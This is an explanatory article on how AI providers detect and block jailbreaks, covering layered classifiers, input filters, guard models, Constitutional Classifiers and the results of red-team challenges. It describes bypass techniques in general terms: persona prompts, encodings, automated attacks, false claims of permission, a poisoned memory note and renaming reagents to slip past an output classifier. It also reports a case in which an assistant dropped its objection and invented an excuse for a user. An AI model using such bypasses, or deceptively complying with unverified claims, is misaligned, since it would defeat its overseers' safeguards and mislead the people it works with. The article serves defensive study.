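# How providers detect and block jailbreaks of chat models, and why these defences remain immature

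## What a jailbreak is and where a provider can stop one

A chat model is a large language model that answers requests in ordinary language. Companies such as OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which runs Claude, want their models to help with nearly everything people ask, except for a few things, above all biological and chemical weapons and attacks on computer systems. They train the model to decline these requests and run separate programs alongside it that look for dangerous requests and answers. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past these safeguards and obtains help the provider meant to block.

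Early jailbreaks were simple. Users told the model to play a character without rules, or hid an instruction inside a longer text, and widely used models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo complied. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, sorts the attacks published since 2023 into seven families, ranging from slightly scrambled wording to systems in which one language model writes and rewrites prompts to attack another. It counts far fewer studies of defences than of attacks, partly because an attacker needs only one method that works.

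### Jailbreaks, harmful requests and prompt injection

The same survey defines a jailbreak formally. The attacker starts with a harmful prompt *P* that a model *M* would normally refuse, applies a transformation *T* (such as a role-play, a cipher, or a long and innocent lead-up), and sends *T(P)* instead. The jailbreak succeeds if the answer, *M(T(P))*, fulfils the intent of *P*. Whoever judges success has to compare the answer with *P*, because *T* may have made the original request unrecognisable.

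A plain harmful request has no *T*, so if someone asks outright for ransomware and the model writes it, the safeguards have a gap, but this is not a jailbreak. A disguised request that produces only a vague or useless answer is not a jailbreak either.

The definition of a jailbreak depends heavily on what the provider meant to block, which can be unclear. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the reported jailbreak behind the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The request was hardly disguised, and it counts as a jailbreak only because the model's safeguards should have stopped some of the output.

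Prompt injection is a different attack that uses many of the same tricks. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, and the page's author has hidden an instruction in it to forward the user's email. The user wants nothing harmful, but a third party has planted instructions in material the model reads. NIST, the US standards agency, defines the term in its glossary entry *prompt injection* as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt from "a higher-trust party such as the application designer".

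Sources differ on how jailbreaking relates to prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied that model, separates "indirect" injection through third-party content from "direct" injection, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. Direct injection is close to jailbreaking, and an earlier NIST report classified jailbreaking as a form of it. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, called that a misclassification. The distinction between jailbreaking and indirect injection matters in practice because a provider can learn something about a jailbreak's attacker from the user's account, whereas in an indirect injection the user is the victim and their account reveals nothing about the attacker.

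### Copied prompts and tailored attacks

Many jailbreak attempts are easy to recognise. People copy a prompt from a forum, claim a permission they do not have, or use a well-known disguise such as a cipher or letters drawn with punctuation marks. Xu and colleagues note that prompts built on human-written strategies tend to reuse the same structures, which makes them easier to detect. False claims of permission are harder to judge, because some people who say they are authorised security testers are telling the truth, and true and false claims look the same in a prompt.

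In an adaptive attack, the attacker adjusts to the defence by sending a request, seeing where it was refused, rewording it or spreading it over several turns, and trying again. OpenAI tests its models against both a fixed set of known adversarial prompts and automated attackers that hold a conversation and change strategy as they go. Against the automated attackers, a model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts.

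That standard is hard to meet. If a model had a 99% chance of resisting each attempt, and the attempts were independent, its chance of resisting a hundred of them would be 0.99^100, or about 37%. Real attempts are not independent. An attacker learns from each refusal, which lowers that chance, but a hundred variations on a trick that doesn't work may all fail together, which raises it.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

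Jailbreaks also differ in how much they unlock. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) grades them, and understanding the grades requires knowing what the company's filters block. The filters block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous requests, and a safety margin of probably harmless requests, which Anthropic deliberately blocks to miss fewer harmful ones.

A minor jailbreak gets through a request that lies in the safety margin, or sometimes in the ambiguous zone next to it. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour and little else. When that behaviour is truly harmful, Anthropic calls the jailbreak "narrow harmful" and usually rates its severity as low to moderate. A universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of prohibited requests without having to be redesigned for each one.

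Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 as minor. It had found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 had identified in the disputed case. But Anthropic was assessing its own product, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, said the severity of that case was still contested.

Providers worry most about universal jailbreaks because serious misuse takes many steps. In a 2025 account of its protections against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic expected an attacker to need dozens of queries over weeks or months. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies similar reasoning to hacking, where useful help takes dozens to hundreds of turns with a model acting as an agent. If every turn needed its own jailbreak, the attack would take more effort and produce worse work.

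The exception is an answer that can do great damage by itself, such as one that reveals an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. Under Anthropic's draft scheme for grading jailbreaks, such an answer can raise the grade even when the technique behind it is narrow.

### One request on its way through a service

Suppose a user wants working attack code for a flaw in a database program and presents the request as a question for an exam they are writing. The provider has up to five chances to stop the attempt, depending on how its service is set up.

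Before the model begins to answer, a safety classifier can check the prompt. A safety classifier is a separate automated system used to decide whether to block a prompt, a response or a whole exchange. When checking a prompt, it has only the request and the earlier conversation to go on. That is enough to catch a copied forum prompt, and blocking it here avoids the computation needed to generate an answer. The exam question is harder to classify because the model might respond with either a paragraph on how such flaws arise or working code, and the prompt doesn't determine which.

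If the request gets through, the model itself may refuse. Refusal training teaches it to decline harmful requests, and it can draw on the whole conversation, including any standing instructions from the provider. But the attacker is trying to influence the model, and the exam story is meant to change how it interprets the request. For biology, OpenAI trains refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same prompts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 presents them as two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards, so some of the refusals a Fable user sees come from outside the model.

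A provider can also check an answer while the model is generating it. An activation probe, which OpenAI calls an activation classifier, is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity (the numbers it computes to produce each word) instead of its text. When OpenAI's classifier detects a suspicious pattern, the service pauses the text being sent to the user while a separate check examines the content. The service then ends the answer if the content is harmful and resumes it if not. This stage may catch attack code even when a cover story disguised the request. However, the check can examine only the part of the answer generated so far, and OpenAI has to train and tune the classifiers for each model because activity patterns differ between models.

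Once the answer is complete, an exchange classifier can read it together with the conversation that led to it. This is the most evidence a single conversation can offer, and it makes clear, for example, whether the model has produced working code. Anthropic runs its biology classifiers on both users' requests and the model's output. The user's purpose remains hidden, because the same knowledge can serve defenders and attackers, a difficulty known as dual use. The classifier also has no access to other conversations in which the user may have collected the remaining pieces. If the service has already shown the text to the user, a block comes late.

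Providers can also review an account's activity after the conversations have taken place. OpenAI runs automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits together, and passes some accounts to human reviewers. Anthropic required customers of Fable 5 to accept 30 days of data retention, at some commercial cost, so that it could study jailbreaks after the fact. Such review can catch a project that someone has split into harmless-looking parts, but by then the user already has the model's answers, and someone who opens a new account may have no history to review. Review is also harder when a business builds on OpenAI's models, because one account can carry many people's requests. OpenAI lets these businesses attach an identifier to each end user's traffic.

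The review's findings can change the earlier checks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter refusal boundary for accounts the company has assessed as higher risk, so the same exam question could be answered for one account and refused for another.

### Counting misses and false alarms

Three measures describe how well a filter works. The invented counts below illustrate them for one day's traffic of 100,000 requests, of which 100 are truly harmful.

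| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. A false positive is a legitimate request that the filter flags as harmful. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that are flagged, here 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, here 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%.

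So a filter that sounds accurate on the first two measures is wrong about eleven of every twelve requests it flags, because harmful requests are rare. If only 50 of the 100,000 were harmful, the same filter's precision would fall to about 4%. Recall and the false positive rate can be measured on a test set, but precision depends on how common misuse is in the traffic, which outsiders rarely know.

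SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested OpenAI's models with their safeguards on. OpenAI reports that recall, the share of requests SecureBio had marked for refusal that the model refused, rose from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 82.9% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The false positive rate, the share of benign requests refused, also rose, from 1% to 4.7%. The tests counted evasive answers as refusals, and the benign requests were not a sample of everyday traffic, so 4.7% is not the share of ordinary questions that Astra refuses.

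Figures for GPT-5.6 show how much one check adds to another. On a set of deliberately difficult cases, OpenAI measured the recall of its monitoring system, leaving aside the model's own refusals:

| | Prompt | Generated answer | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

If the columns cover the same cases and the overall figure counts a catch by either check, two independent checks would both have missed only about 1% of the biology cases and 5% of the cybersecurity cases. The actual shares were 5% and 19%. On these assumptions, the two checks mostly miss the same cybersecurity requests, and adding the prompt check to the answer check caught less than one percentage point more of them. The number of layers is therefore a poor guide to how much protection they give.

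### Models that users run themselves

Most of these layers work only because the request passes through the provider's computers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without sending anything to the developer. They don't have to run a separate classifier on the prompts or answers, and the developer has no account to review. A company that hosts the model for others can add filters, but these apply only to that company's customers.

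Refusal training does come with a model's parameters, but it is easier to defeat once an attacker has them. Xu and colleagues distinguish attackers who can only send prompts and read replies from attackers with full access to a model's internals, who can use its parameters to optimise a prompt directly. Their survey leaves out attackers who retrain the model. Anyone who has the parameters can do this, and it may make a jailbreak unnecessary. The developer also can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

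Commercial services control all these layers, so their defences could be called immature only for other reasons. No provider can guarantee that its safeguards will hold, and Anthropic judges full robustness "probably impossible" for any model. The industry also has no common measure of how serious a given jailbreak is. Finally, providers make repairs after each discovery. With GPT-5.6, for example, OpenAI undertook to reproduce jailbreaks as people reported them, block them and test again.

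## Screening prompts for known attack patterns

A program can screen a prompt for copied jailbreaks and familiar tricks before the model processes it. Simple input filters use up to four steps: they undo disguises in the text, match it against known jailbreak phrases, measure how improbable it is, and run it through a small classifier.

The best-known prompts that ask a model to play a character without rules are called DAN, short for "do anything now". Suppose a user copies one from an old forum post, puts spaces between the letters of its key phrase, and asks the character for a pancake recipe.

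### Four checks on one persona prompt

A phrase list can't match a phrase whose letters have spaces between them, so the filter starts by restoring the plain text. It joins separated letters, replaces digits that stand in for letters, and decodes common encodings such as Base64, which writes any data as a string of ordinary characters.

Models can sometimes decode disguised text that a phrase list doesn't match. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, sent disguised prompts to seven small open-weight models, and an AI judge found at least some harmful content in 62.3% of the answers. But the judge rated only 7.1% as fully harmful, and a preliminary human check found much lower rates of harm. The filter can undo only the disguises its developers anticipated.

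Next, the filter compares the restored text with a list of patterns, each written to match many variants of a phrase. The persona prompt matches at once. Niloy and Rahaman tried a list of nine patterns covering personas, attempts to override instructions and signs of encoding. The list cut successful attacks from 10 to 7 out of 20 on one model and from 9 to 5 on another, and blocked none of ten benign prompts. The samples were tiny, and the automatic scoring sometimes counted refusals as successes.

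The third check uses a language model to measure how surprising the text is. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it. For a text of *n* tokens, perplexity is:

PPL = exp( −(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*(*xᵢ* | *x₁*, …, *xᵢ₋₁*) )

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities. If three tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, or 4. If the last token is instead part of a garbled string and has a probability of 1/8,000, the perplexity rises to 40. The filter blocks text whose perplexity is above a chosen limit.

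Perplexity can expose attacks that use a computer to search for a string of characters that makes the model comply, because many such strings are gibberish. A long, fluent prompt can hide a short string by lowering the average perplexity, so a filter may have to score the text in short stretches. The persona prompt passes this check because, with its spacing restored, it is ordinary English. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *DoubtProbe* that DAN-style prompts often show no conspicuous anomalies. Niloy and Rahaman also tested what they called a perplexity filter, but it scored features such as special characters and mixed scripts instead of computing perplexity. It stopped no additional attacks on either model.

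A filter can use a small text classifier, trained on many attacks and many ordinary prompts, instead of hand-written patterns. The classifier scores each prompt, and the filter blocks those that score above a threshold. *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, Meta's documentation for one such classifier, reports scores of 0.001 for a greeting and 1.000 for an instruction to ignore previous instructions. The persona prompt would probably also score close to 1, so the filter would block it.

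The model card for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* classifier defines a malicious prompt as one that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not it is potentially harmful. By that definition, flagging a prompt that tries to override earlier instructions just to ask about pancakes is correct, but anyone counting blocked harmless requests would record a false positive.

The model card also shows how much the threshold matters. On Meta's private test set, the first Prompt Guard and the current one rank attacks above benign prompts almost equally well, scoring 0.987 and 0.998 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But when Meta set the threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, the old version caught 21.2% of attacks and the new one caught 97.5%. The second comparison is more useful because a provider with millions of ordinary users needs a low false positive rate.

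### Filters that developers can add

Developers who build on someone else's model can use ready-made filters. Microsoft includes Prompt Shields in its Foundry platform. Meta offers Prompt Guard 2 to detect attacks and Llama Guard 4 (NVIDIA, *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*) to detect harmful content. OpenAI has a free moderation service (*Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers*, 2026) and two open-weight models that apply a developer's own rules (*gpt-oss-safeguard technical report*, 2025).

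| Filter | What it reads | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields | User prompts; documents, emails and web pages from third parties | Whether it detected an attack, and whether it filtered the content |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Text, up to 512 tokens at a time | "Benign" or "malicious", with a score |
| Llama Guard 4 | Text and images, in prompts and responses | "Safe" or "unsafe", with the categories violated |
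| omni-moderation | Text and images | An overall flag, a flag and score for each category, and the type of input that triggered it |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Text, together with a written policy | A label under that policy, with the model's reasoning |

Prompt Shields and Prompt Guard screen for manipulation, while Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service screen for harmful subject matter. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *OpenAI Moderation* lists 13 categories for the OpenAI service, including hate, self-harm, violence and illicit activity, but none for jailbreaks. The service would therefore probably not flag the pancake prompt. Prompt Guard, in turn, could pass a blunt request for bomb-making instructions because it involves no manipulation. A developer needs both kinds of filter to catch both prompts.

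Microsoft divides attacks in user prompts into four classes: attempts to change the system's rules, fake conversations inserted into a prompt, role-play, and encoding. Developers choose whether Microsoft's Prompt Shields blocks a detected attack or only records it. If it only records the attack, the result can read "detected: true, filtered: false", and the prompt still reaches the model. Older guides may use other names, since Microsoft previously called the user-prompt check "Jailbreak risk detection". It has also renamed the wider Azure AI Content Safety product, according to an updated notice on Microsoft's *Enhance AI security with Azure Prompt Shields and Azure AI Content Safety* (2025).

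Prompt Guard has a 512-token limit, so developers have to split longer prompts into segments and scan each one. This works if one segment contains an obvious override, but it is less suited to an attack whose meaning emerges only from several segments together. OpenAI's service can cover more of an exchange because, according to OpenAI, developers can ask for moderation scores on both the prompt and the answer in the same request that generates the answer.

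These are general-purpose tools. Large model developers also train classifiers for their own services, often for narrower and more dangerous subjects.

### Jailbreaks tested against the whole pipeline

Studies of jailbreaks have often tested models without the filters used in commercial services. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested models and filters together. They assembled 417 harmful prompts in ten categories and paired each with a benign prompt on the same topic. They ran ten published attacks across seven models, five open-weight and two commercial, and applied six filters to the prompts and, where the filter allowed it, to the answers. They counted a jailbreak as successful only if the prompt passed the filter, the model gave a harmful answer, and that answer also passed.

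Xin and colleagues found that nearly every attack technique could be detected by at least one filter. An attack called TAP, for example, uses a language model to keep rewriting a prompt until another model complies. With no filter, TAP succeeded 98% of the time against the open-weight model Mistral-7B. OpenAI's moderation service let 28% of the attempts through, Llama Guard 8%, and OpenAI's general-purpose model o3, used as a filter, 1%. They concluded that earlier work may have overstated how often jailbreaks succeed in practice.

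How far it did so depends on the filter. The first two columns below show results on ordinary requests without a jailbreak. The last column shows how many ReNeLLM attempts got past each filter when the target was GPT-4o. ReNeLLM is an attack that rewrites a request and places it inside another task. Without a filter, it succeeded 76% of the time.

| Filter | Harmful requests caught | Benign requests flagged | Jailbreak attempts let through |
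|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI moderation | 77% | 5% | 39% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 3% |
| Prompt Guard, first version | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| InjecGuard | 46% | 6% | 5% |
| GradSafe | 98% | 12% | 97% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 1% |

An attempt that gets past the filter may still fail, because the model can refuse or give a useless answer. Even so, detection rates vary widely. GradSafe, which examines how a prompt would affect a model's parameters, caught almost all plain harmful requests but almost none of the disguised ones. The first Prompt Guard stopped every jailbreak attempt only because it flagged every prompt, including benign ones, so its detection rates don't show whether it can recognise attacks.

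Counting an attack as detected if at least one of six filters catches it is also generous, because a provider has to choose its filters before it knows which attack is coming. A provider could use o3, but it took about 16 times as long as OpenAI's moderation service and cost about one cent per sample.

Xin and colleagues also found that the filters need a better balance between catching harm and leaving benign requests alone. The filters wrongly flagged requests for a tutorial on the history of bomb technology and a poem about the Holocaust. The researchers matched the benign prompts to harmful topics, so the false positive rates in the table are probably higher than they would be in everyday traffic.

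None of these attacks was designed to get past the filter. In a small follow-up, Xin and colleagues had TAP keep trying until its output also passed OpenAI's moderation service. Its success rate with the filter in place rose from 28.4% to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% without a filter. The average number of rounds rose from about two to between three and four. Earlier studies may therefore have overstated how well copied attacks work against a filtered service, but there is much less reason to think they overstated how well a persistent attacker can do.

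### Harmful content, over-refusal and delay

A filter that catches more harmful requests may also block more legitimate ones or keep users waiting. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compared filters on all three counts. The benchmarking company partnered with NVIDIA on the comparison, which included NVIDIA's filters, but says it conducted the analysis independently.

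Each filter classified 7,232 prompts from three public datasets. Most came from ToxicChat, a collection of real messages to a public chatbot, of which about 7% are toxic. Another set, XSTest, contains 250 safe prompts that use words often associated with unsafe requests, and 200 unsafe ones. The headline score was F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

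Artificial Analysis found that some filters caught more unsafe prompts but blocked more safe ones, while others blocked fewer safe prompts but missed more unsafe ones. It did not name a best filter. It suggests that developers of a consumer chat product may prefer to miss a few unsafe prompts, whereas developers of a medical tool may accept more false alarms. How much a filter delays a response depends partly on whether it checks the input or the output. A service can run an input check while the model is working, but it may have to hold back generated text for an output check.

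F1 also falls when harmful requests are rare, because it includes precision. A filter with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate has an F1 of about 0.94 if half the prompts are harmful, but only about 0.15 if one in a thousand is.

Another comparison, *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested 14 open filters on 79,331 samples. Qwen Guard had the highest recall, 83.97%, but still missed about one harmful sample in six. It had four billion parameters and beat models several times its size. Results also vary a good deal between tests. On Meta's own test set, which NVIDIA reproduces, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of unsafe English answers and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones.

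Artificial Analysis tested whether filters recognise harmful prompts, which is not quite the same as recognising jailbreaks. Yin and colleagues tested jailbreaks directly, including 390 DAN-style prompts against the open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B. These succeeded 42.8% of the time with no defence and 32.8% behind Llama Guard 4. The researchers were promoting their own defence, which still let 24.9% succeed. A phrase list can easily match old persona prompts in their original wording, but this family of attacks remains hard for filters that judge a prompt's meaning.

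### What attackers type

Criminals may not need attacks as elaborate as the ones researchers publish. In August 2026, Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* reported on prompt histories that hackers had accidentally exposed online. The underlying analysis, *Keep going bro, you've got this* by Cisco's threat research group, Talos, draws on logs from computers running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, tools in which a model can write and run code.

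Cisco Talos found that attackers usually just claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Some said they owned the equipment. Others described their work as a bug bounty, in which a company pays people to find flaws in its systems, or as a capture-the-flag contest, a hacking competition on practice targets. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or other elaborate tricks.

In one case, a man running a bulk-mail operation asked an assistant about emailing millions of addresses. The assistant objected that the recipients had never signed up and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". He then claimed they were former users of his site. The assistant accepted this without evidence, dropped its objection, and invented an explanation for why the dataset names contradicted his story.

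The models didn't always comply. One refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation. Another resisted helping a user build tools to flood websites with traffic, but only after writing the basic ones. A third attacker met resistance and switched to a model without safeguards. Simple claims often worked in the logs, but Cisco Talos gives neither the number of logs nor a success rate, and people who leave their logs exposed may be less careful than other attackers.

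A pattern filter has little to match in a claim like "This is my own server." The sentence is ordinary English, so there is no disguise to undo and its perplexity is low. A model may be allowed to help people test their own systems, and the user claims to be doing that. Prompt Guard looks for attempts to override the model's instructions, and the claim doesn't contain one. A developer could add the phrase to a blocklist, but the filter would then block every system administrator who used it truthfully.

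Some of the other methods Cisco Talos found would also show a filter few signs of an attack. Attackers split projects across sessions and files so that each request looked harmless. The operators of the attack toolkit Hephaestus divided the work among more than a dozen specialised agents and described the tasks in neutral verbs. Cisco Talos found little or no sign that the models had resisted.

One actor stored a note in the assistant's persistent memory, telling it to work without ethical refusals and to treat all targets as approved. A pattern filter might recognise that wording. But the note applied to every later session without his having to repeat it, so a filter that checked only his new messages would have missed it.

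The logs also contained what appeared to be legitimate research. One user had set up a workspace for a real bug bounty programme, listing the systems in scope and the kinds of test the rules excluded. The model helped produce more than 40 findings.

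## Training classifiers from written rules

A text classifier learns from labelled examples, which people need time to collect and label. Anthropic wanted classifiers for a few narrow and very dangerous subjects, and wanted to be able to change quickly what they block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which researchers write a set of rules in plain English, called a constitution, and a language model writes the examples. Anthropic rolled out a much cheaper replacement for this first generation in early 2026, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

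### From one rule to many examples

The published rules for chemical weapons consist of two lists. The harmful list covers acquiring, producing and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals, and evading checks by suppliers and export authorities. The harmless list is much longer. It includes everyday chemistry, such as medicines and school experiments, and unrelated subjects, such as gardening. It also includes phishing scams and fake IDs, because the classifier is meant to detect only chemical weapons. Some harmless entries, such as "purification of natural gas", share words with the harmful list, which probably helps to stop the classifier from treating words like "purification" as a sign of danger.

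A "helpful-only" model, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, writes questions for each category and then answers them. The researchers use this model because an ordinary chat model would refuse to write many of the examples. A second model removes any remaining refusals. The researchers then create more examples by translating the existing ones, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. The table shows invented examples for one rule of each kind.

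| Step | Permitted | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The chemistry of cooking and baking | Acquiring restricted chemicals |
| Question | Why does baking soda make a cake rise? | A request for help getting past a supplier's checks |
| Answers | An explanation of the gas the soda gives off | One answer that helps and one that doesn't |
| Copies | A French translation, a paraphrase, a role-play | The same |
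| Label | Harmless | Harmful, except for the unhelpful answer |

Harmful and harmless examples get the same disguises, so the classifier can't treat French or role-play as evidence of harm. Ciphers are an exception. Sharma and colleagues trained the input classifier to block any attempt to set up coded communication, so even a user who taught the model a secret alphabet to ask about cakes should trigger a block.

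To limit over-blocking, the researchers also added a pool of harmless questions and answers, which came from contractors rather than users' conversations. The harmless rules help catch attacks too. With the number of acceptable false positives fixed, adding examples generated from the harmless list improved robustness to jailbreaks by over 40%. A classifier that confuses questions about baking with questions about weapons needs a high threshold to avoid blocking the harmless ones, and a high threshold lets more attacks through.

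More training data didn't always improve the classifiers. For the prototype, a model read descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and invented new attacks to train on. Many of these attacks produced answers that no longer addressed the harmful question, and training on them made the classifiers worse. The researchers filtered the attacks for the prototype and didn't use model-invented attacks in the later version.

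### Stopping an answer midway

The system has two classifiers, both language models with extra training. The input classifier reads the conversation inside a template that explains the task and ends with the unfinished sentence "The dialog was". The score is the probability that the classifier continues with "harmful".

The output classifier has to judge an answer while the user is already reading it. After each token, it uses the text so far to estimate the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the service stops the answer. For example, if the threshold is 0.7 and the estimates after four successive sentences are 0.02, 0.04, 0.35 and 0.82, the user sees the first three sentences and at least part of the fourth.

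A service can't take back a decision to stop, so a single high score ends the answer even if later scores would have been low. The training reflects this. Each example answer has one label for the whole text, and the researchers compare that label with a prediction *p* at every token *t*:

*p_t* = (1 − ω) × σ(*z_t*) + ω × max(σ(*z*₁), …, σ(*z_t*))

Here *z_t* is the classifier's raw score at token *t*, and σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. At first, the classifier learns from its score at each token separately. By the end, it learns from the highest score so far, so one false alarm early in a harmless answer counts as an error at every later token. Using the highest score from the start could make training unstable.

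An answer may already contain harmful information by the time the classifier stops it. Sharma and colleagues tested for this using 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, of which the later version of the system blocked 96.7%. They cut each answer that the output classifier had blocked at the point where the classifier's score first crossed the threshold. A model judged that 117 of the shortened answers were still harmful, so the system had stopped too late in 1.17% of attempts, in addition to the 3.3% it hadn't blocked at all.

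The software around the classifier can fail too. During tests of the prototype, an error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. This error was responsible for one participant's apparent universal jailbreak.

### The prototype and its 183 attackers

Sharma and colleagues tested the prototype through a bug bounty. They invited 405 people to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, described the system's design to them, and offered up to $15,000 for a single technique that would get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted 183 people as active, meaning each had sent at least 15 queries and been blocked by the classifiers at least three times. They estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). The often-quoted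 figure of "over 3,000 hours" is the lower end of that range.

The researchers graded the answers against a list of key points drawn from a helpful-only model's answers to the same questions. An attack succeeded on a question if its answer covered at least half as many of these points as a typical helpful-only answer. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, the best participant succeeded on six questions, and only by combining several reports.

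The scores may also overstate how useful many of the successes were. Participants often replaced a dangerous term with a vague one, or got the model to write a very long answer that happened to include many of the listed points. These answers scored well even when they lacked the details someone would need to carry out the harmful task.

Sharma and colleagues used the results to estimate how much the classifiers might hinder a real weapons project. They assumed that each step succeeds 95% of the time with a detailed answer and 50% of the time with a partial one. They also assumed that an attacker as good as their best participant gets detailed answers for 60% of steps and partial answers for the rest, which gives a 77% chance of completing each step (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5). A project of 50 steps would then succeed about 8% of the time with an unguarded model (0.95^50) and about twice in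 a million attempts with the guarded one (0.77^50). But this calculation assumes that one failed step ends the project. A real attacker could ask again or correct the mistake, so the true reduction is likely to be much smaller.

The prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. No company could sell a general assistant that refused so many requests. The test showed that classifiers could hold off skilled attackers for a long time, but not that they could do so without refusing more requests than ordinary users would accept.

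### A version with fewer refusals

For the next version, the researchers wrote many more rules describing harmless content, adjusted the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also narrowed the subject to chemical weapons. Anthropic's announcement of the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports a test on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only its refusal training, and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers added.

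The starting rate was so high partly because Sharma and colleagues had discarded prompts that failed even against a helpful-only model. They also assembled 5,681 attempts from techniques and disguises that they had held out when generating the training data, so the test measured more than performance on familiar examples. Some of the attacks were designed to get past classifiers, but the researchers generated them in advance, so the test did not cover adaptive attacks.

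On 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Claude.ai, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 conversations, too few to rule out chance. People who ask about chemistry had more reason to notice the change:

| Test set | Share blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---:|
| Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% |
| Users' chemistry questions | 3.4% |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test | 1.5% |
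| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test | 26% |

The first two rows count only refusals beyond those the model would have made anyway. Larger classifiers generally made fewer mistakes on the two chemistry tests, which suggests that the smaller ones had trouble with advanced chemistry. The breadth of the rules also mattered. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's wider range of weapons, the false positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%.

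Sharma and colleagues estimated that the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They based this on a sample of 1,000 exchanges in which inputs averaged about 19,300 tokens and answers about 600, so nearly all the extra cost came from having a second model read long prompts.

The researchers also tested each part of the defence on a sample of prompts from the bug bounty. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a helpful-only model and 14% against one with refusal training. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. Refusal training made little difference because participants had written many of the prompts to sound harmless, which is also why so few of them got a harmful answer from the helpful-only model.

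### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic put a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online for a week and invited anyone to attack it. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 people who passed at least the first question, and estimated that they spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. A second came close, but had to feed the model parts of the last answer and rework the technique for some of the other questions. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

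The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone building a weapon would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could investigate users who kept triggering them and fix any weaknesses. But participants had only seven days, and real attackers can continue for longer.

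Later tests, reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), confirmed the earlier success. People attacking a first-generation system that guarded a newer model sent 695,000 queries. Thirteen attacks got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Four got it to answer all eight, and the people who found them reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. A universal jailbreak therefore took a skilled person days of work, which would discourage casual users but not a determined group.

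Part of the weakness came from using two separate classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who told the model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". The output classifier checked only the answer, which looked like cooking advice, and the input classifier ran before there was an answer to check.

### New rules and gaps in the old ones

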